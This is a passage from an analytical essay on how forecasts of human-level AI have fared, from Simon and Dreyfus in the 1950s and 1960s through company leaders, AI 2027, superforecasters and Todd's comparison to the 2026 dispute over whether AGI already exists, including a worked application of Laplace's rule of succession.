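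Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed that collection of 257 predictions made since the 1950s. They assigned a single date to each of the 95 predictions that gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. The dates varied widely. Whatever the year, the most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

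Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had taken to mean "this person is an expert" apparently recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared on both sides. Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by who had made them:

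| Group | Forecast AI in 10–25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but forecasts seem to differ considerably between groups. People who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic, as we would expect whether or not they knew more than others. The forecasters are also not a representative sample of any wider group. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of 65 individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one blogger's questions in 2011 and 2012.

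Muehlhauser concluded that excitement did peak from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers exaggerate some of the best-known examples. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of it made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. The common story that experts have predicted thinking machines every decade since the 1950s therefore describes a few famous people much better than the field.

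### Dreyfus as a forecaster

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used Dreyfus's 1965 paper as one of their case studies. They classed him as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, and thought this made his success more impressive. He had predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and had given good reasons, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language and the role of unconscious processes in recognising things. They faulted him for pushing his claims to extremes. He thought digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but Dreyfus's paper impressed him too.

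Someone who always answers "no" when asked whether a machine will soon do something will be right about every missed deadline without understanding anything. Dreyfus did better than that, because he named obstacles that researchers then ran into. But his reasons were much stronger against the methods of the time than against digital computers in general. A review of his 1972 book in The New York Review of Books made a similar complaint at the time. The reviewer thought it quite likely that simple human tasks would need systems nobody had yet imagined, but found Dreyfus's claim to have proved a limit exaggerated. The reviewer also pointed out that old defeats at chess were becoming less useful for judging the prospects for AI.

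### Late dates and false impossibilities

| Subject | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon, 1957: world champion by 1967 | Dreyfus, 1965: little headway for digital computers. Levy, 1968: no computer will beat me by 1978 | Levy won his bet; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Theorems | Simon, 1957: an important new one by 1967. Gelernter, 1960: interesting number theory by 1963 | Dreyfus, 1965: little headway in harder mathematics | Robbins problem solved in 1996; much larger claims in 2026, many of them unchecked |
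| Music | Simon, 1957: of value to critics by 1967 | Hofstadter, 1979: composing like Bach requires having lived | EMI fooled an audience in 1997; its artistic value is disputed |
| Psychology | Simon, 1957: most theories in the form of programs, or statements about them, by 1967 | Psychologists and mathematicians criticised the claim | Partly true of the study of thinking, false of psychology as a whole |
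| Translation | Dostert, 1954: important fields in three to five years | Bar-Hillel, 1960: full quality impossible. ALPAC, 1966: none in immediate prospect | Poor for decades; now in daily use, with people still needed for some work |
| General AI | Simon, 1960: any work by 1980. Good, 1965: probably by 2000. Minsky, 1967: within a generation. Moravec, 1988: about 2010 | Shannon, 1963: a long way off, if ever | Every date passed without it |

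The enthusiasts were much better at predicting what computers would do in particular fields than when they would do it. Chess took forty years instead of ten, and the Robbins proof came after thirty-nine. They had seen the first problems solved quickly and had no way of measuring how hard the remaining ones were. Every date in the table for general AI was wrong, but we can't tell from a missed date how much longer general AI will take. Nor does the delay in chess justify multiplying new forecasts by four. It is reasonable to distrust any date based mainly on a forecaster's excitement about a few early programs.

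Sceptics' claims that machines could not do certain tasks failed in two ways. Sometimes the task did not require the human ability they thought it did. Hofstadter thought that unbeatable chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue succeeded without it. At other times the task did require something like that ability, but a machine acquired it in a way the sceptics had not considered. Translation requires knowledge of the world, for example, but trained networks could get enough of it from text. In both cases the sceptics had assumed that the way people do a task was the only way to do it.

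Sceptics who limited their forecasts to a period did far better. Levy named ten years, ALPAC spoke only of the immediate prospect, and Shannon expected little from nerve nets for a decade or two. All three were right, and none had to claim that a machine could never do the job. Their forecasts count against Simon's timetable, but they don't support the view that human understanding is beyond computers, because someone who thought the brain was a computer could have made the same forecasts.

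## Forecasts of general AI since 2016, compared with results

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, thinks that AI companies are repeating the mistake of 1957. In an October 2025 lecture quoted by R&D World, he said he had heard "we're going to solve it next year with a little bit more data" for a quarter of a century. Hanna and Bender (2025) make a similar charge in *The Myth of AGI*. They call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that people use the term to inspire awe, much as the founders of AI did. They cite a 1956 report in which Minsky described human beings as "very complicated machines".

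### What company leaders said, and what they stood to gain

In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", but did not define it. He was speaking alongside President Trump at the launch of Stargate, a huge data-centre project that SoftBank was helping to fund and OpenAI was going to use.

In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*). OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, from its 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

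Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". He meant an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". But when they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

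Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has twice claimed that AGI exists. In the spring he used the term to mean an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he wrote "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* prints the whole message, which also mentions the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 "coming online next".

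According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly counted a system as AGI if it could generate at least $100 billion in profit, and OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once it reached AGI. The two companies dropped that condition in April 2026, so by September OpenAI had nothing to gain under the contract from declaring AGI, though it still wanted investors and customers. The launch materials included Astra's mathematics and puzzle scores but left out its score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. GDPval is closer to the charter's definition of AGI than those other tests are.

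These interests are a good reason to check what the speakers say, but they don't make it false. Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender's essay, for example, recommends their own book. The lack of definitions is a more serious problem, because nobody can show that Son's "very soon" or Brockman's "spiritual concept" was wrong. A fair comparison needs forecasts with a date and a way to tell whether they came true.

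### Forecasts whose dates have passed

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had judged one correct and four wrong, using two language models to check its verdicts. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most, so the individual cases are more informative than the total.

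In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to revive neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. But the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

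The headcount shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well software would perform. A hospital might need more radiologists even if software read some images better than they did. In a 2020 study, a system from Google read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But radiologists also read many other kinds of image, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. By 2021 no system could do all of this, or even read every kind of image. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He had treated a job as a single task, a habit Mitchell also complains of.

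In 2020 Elon Musk gave AI less than five years to become "vastly smarter than humans". In April 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. His AI company, xAI, was raising money that year. Both deadlines fell in 2025, and both forecasts were wrong. At the end of 2025 the best models could solve very hard mathematical problems but were still unreliable at ordinary office tasks.

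Altman's forecast is harder to score, partly because he said only what might happen. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. The Ledger counts this as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, agree that general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, but they also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. Altman was roughly right about programming and wrong about most other work.

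Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In April Microsoft's chief executive put the share in his company's projects at 20 to 30 per cent. By September the software industry as a whole was still far below 90 per cent. In October Amodei said that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. He had not said in March whose code he meant, but few listeners would have thought he meant only Anthropic's.

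The Ledger's one success is a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about AI. In a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had not said this was likely, but he did better than Christiano because he gave a higher probability to something that happened, which a list of hits and misses cannot show.

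### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave critics far more to check, because it described month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and produce superhuman AI during 2027. People often read it as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that 2027 was their most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought its arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and every other year less, and still think that superhuman AI will probably arrive after 2027.

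Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded its first year by pace, meaning actual progress divided by predicted progress. For example, a rise of five points in the time they had predicted ten was a pace of 0.5. They estimated an overall pace of about 0.65 for the quantitative predictions, and in July 2026 raised this to about 0.75. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

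These two graded their own forecasts, which can lead to leniency, but they published every item and gave themselves an unflattering total. Their result for METR's time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the graph they published in 2025 contained an error and its curve did not match their model. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as the model predicted but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph. The lower figure seems fairer, since readers saw the graph. If they count every prediction equally instead of averaging by category, the overall pace rises from about 0.65 to 0.75.

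The scenario was slightly too fast, but it was far more accurate about 2025 than Musk was. The first year's results don't test its most important claim, that AI will speed up AI research enormously once it can do most of the work.

### How the cautious did

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. The experts put the chance of its happening by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. One such surprise should make us less confident in a forecaster's view of AI, though it does not prove the forecaster was careless, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

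The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Forecasts about AI have been too high as well as too low. In an earlier tournament analysed for Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly close. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7. Their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88 per cent and the result was 81.

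Sceptics who named a particular limit have often been proved wrong, as Bar-Hillel was. In a 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that no text explained this, and that a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Language models were giving the right answer within about a year. They learned to do so from ordinary text, as they had with the nearly identical example of the cup on the robot's tray.

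Marcus has a mixed record. He predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and in August 2025 it did. He also argued in 2022 that making language models larger would not solve their main problems, and companies have since relied heavily on other methods, such as training models to reason step by step. But when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and Schmidt was right. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called Astra impressive and said that its use of symbolic models vindicated him, because he had long argued that AI needed them. He was right that such models would be useful, but Astra learned to build them through training, which most people who share his view had not expected.

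### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, that AI experts had also expected too little, and that company leaders were nearly the only people who had expected too much. He could also score his own answers, because he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025.

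| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
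| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. He had guessed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow part of the way back to its old rate. He had also not fully appreciated that when scores grow by a steady multiple, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

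The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but mathematicians have not finished checking it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean, and that a specialist at MIT found no fault in a series of independent technical checks. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later cut it to 76,000 lines. The Clay Institute had not yet accepted the proof. If either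 solution holds up, the median forecast was nearly thirty years too late.

One weakness of Todd's method is that it scores some forecasts before their deadlines. He published in October, but four of the five rows in the table already have results for forecasts about the end of 2026. Scoring early finds more underestimates than overestimates, because only a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline. Todd expected AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of the year, and he says this may be too high.

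The results are also related, because if models improve faster than expected, their mathematics and programming scores will exceed forecasts, and revenue may too. Five such underestimates may therefore reflect a single mistake. Developers also work hard to improve most of these measures. Cautious forecasts were correct about the wider economy, where Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national income or employment by now.

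The choice of forecasters also seems to matter. Epoch's respondents correctly expected a score of about 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less than 32 per cent by the end of 2026. The two organisers may not have scored the test in exactly the same way, however.

Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. This correction is useful but generous, because a forecast can take three times as long as promised to come true and still count as nearly right. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long as he predicted to come true.

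### How much seventy years without success should count

People have been trying to build general AI since 1956 and have always failed, so someone might say that none of this matters much. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to work out how much such a record of failure should count.

Suppose that general AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that we have no idea what the chance is, so we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance that the next m years will also bring no success is

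(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

On this calculation, after seventy years of failure, the chance that general AI does not arrive in the next ten years is 71/81, or about 88 per cent, so the chance that it does is about 12 per cent. The chance of arrival reaches 50 per cent only if the period is extended from ten years to 71.

A 12 per cent chance does not make general AI imminent, but it is much too high to ignore. The record of failure by itself therefore supports neither the enthusiasts nor people who think general AI is impossible.

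The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Treating all values as equally likely gives general AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year, which is absurd. Used in 1957, after one year of failure, the rule would have given an 83 per cent chance of success by 1967, a forecast about as overconfident as Simon's. If we instead start with a chance of 1 in 300 for the first year, then after seventy years of failure the chance of success in the next ten is only 2.6 per cent.

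Laplace's rule cannot be used to test whether general AI is impossible either, because it assumes that general AI is possible. We can instead start with even odds, as of 1956, that it is possible. If we also assume that general AI, if possible, had a 50 per cent chance of being achieved in the first year, seventy years of failure reduce the chance that it is possible to 1.4 per cent. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, they reduce it only to 45 per cent. Long failure is therefore strong evidence against the view that general AI would come quickly, but weak evidence against the view that it would take a long time.

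The rule's biggest weakness is that it considers only the number of years. It would give 12 per cent today even if computer programs had not improved since 1975. To include what we know about present systems, we can write 12 per cent as odds of 10 to 71 and multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if general AI will arrive within ten years than if it will not. If we would be five times as likely to see systems like today's when general AI is less than ten years away, the odds become 50 to 71, a chance of 41 per cent. If we would be only half as likely to see them, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Nobody can measure this multiplier, and most of the disagreement between informed people is about its value.

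### New evidence and changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, publishes updates to its members' forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had expected. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August.

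METR then published a report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance three months earlier. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

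The AI Futures dates have moved both earlier and later, whereas I. J. Good's kept moving later, and the group gives its reasons for each change. But its model gave a probability of less than 4 per cent to something that seems to have happened three months later, and the group admits that it has not worked out what went wrong. The model is therefore not very reliable, and the new dates may be as unreliable as the old ones.

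Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasts like these rely on the wrong evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at data from inside OpenAI and Google on how employees use AI. He finds that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can complete only much shorter pieces of it on its own. From June to October, the length of task that AI could do at OpenAI with 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply.

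Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not published anything as detailed, while the AI Futures group relies mainly on METR's report about Anthropic. So the two sides are partly describing different companies. Naam's argument would be much weaker if OpenAI's researchers were also working twice as fast because of AI. The November forecasts depend mainly on METR's estimate, and would lose that support if the estimate turned out to be based on employees' overestimates of their own speed.

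### The dispute over whether general AI already exists

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence cannot require being good at everything, because no human is. They also cited success in Turing's test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time, above the 30 per cent in Turing's prediction.

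Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses Chen and his colleagues of changing the definition. The three critics prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. A benchmark tests a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train models on questions very similar to those it asks.

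They also argue that very different processes can produce the same answer. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and human judges often gave news outlets the same reliability rating. But when the evidence was limited or mixed, the human judges became less confident or refused to judge, while the models stayed confident.

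The news study is good evidence because it shows a different process leading to a worse result. Without such a result, the difference in process does not help their case. The definition they chose, Legg and Hutter's, is only about achieving goals, so a system that achieved them in a completely inhuman way would still be intelligent.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is another forecast, so it cannot show what AI can do now. They also note that only a minority of companies report worthwhile returns from AI, but a technology can work long before companies profit from it. Electric motors worked from the beginning, yet factories took decades to gain much from them because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and machines.

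Chen and his colleagues are right that people should not demand perfection from a machine. But a five-minute conversation tests very little of what people do, and people easily attribute understanding to a program, as they did long ago with ELIZA. If general AI means doing nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, no system had reached it by February 2026.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra with many proposed tests of AGI and concludes that none is generally accepted. One test consists of ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet in 2024. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. According to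 Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus thought in September that Astra might manage one or two.

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, used an easier standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November. He asked whether Anthropic's newest model could match most human experts in most of the intellectual work that people do on a computer. He admits that this leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. He asked the model to start a business needing no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, and read public documents from 201 local governments for the first issues. But his answer was "almost", because the model still falls well behind people at important parts of many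 tasks.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts now range from next year to the middle of the century. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several of them and points out that the boldest, "AGI 2027", does not define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich made that prediction in his annual *State of AI Report*. He scores his predictions every year, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but it is not clear how he could score this one.

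| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, November 2026 | AI at or above expert level in economically important fields | Between mid-2027 and the end of 2028 |
| Shane Legg, late 2026 | AGI | 65% chance by 2028 |
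| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs | Median 2050 |

Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* describes the letter in which Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his forecast to the investors in his fund, so he has a financial stake in it. Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, also works for a company that sells AI, but he was already giving 2028 as his central date in 2011, when hardly anyone was paying for neural networks. He has kept that date for fifteen years, while most other people have moved theirs closer to it.

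In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks it would be a mistake to ignore the possibility or to make plans that work only if it happens.

The panel's median of 2050 is closer to the other forecasts than it looks. Its members answered in April and May, before Astra, the mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. Their definition is also much stricter than Mollick's, because it requires AI to beat the best tenth of experts and sets a limit on cost. A person could believe that AI will do most office work by 2030 and still expect it to take far longer to meet the panel's standard.
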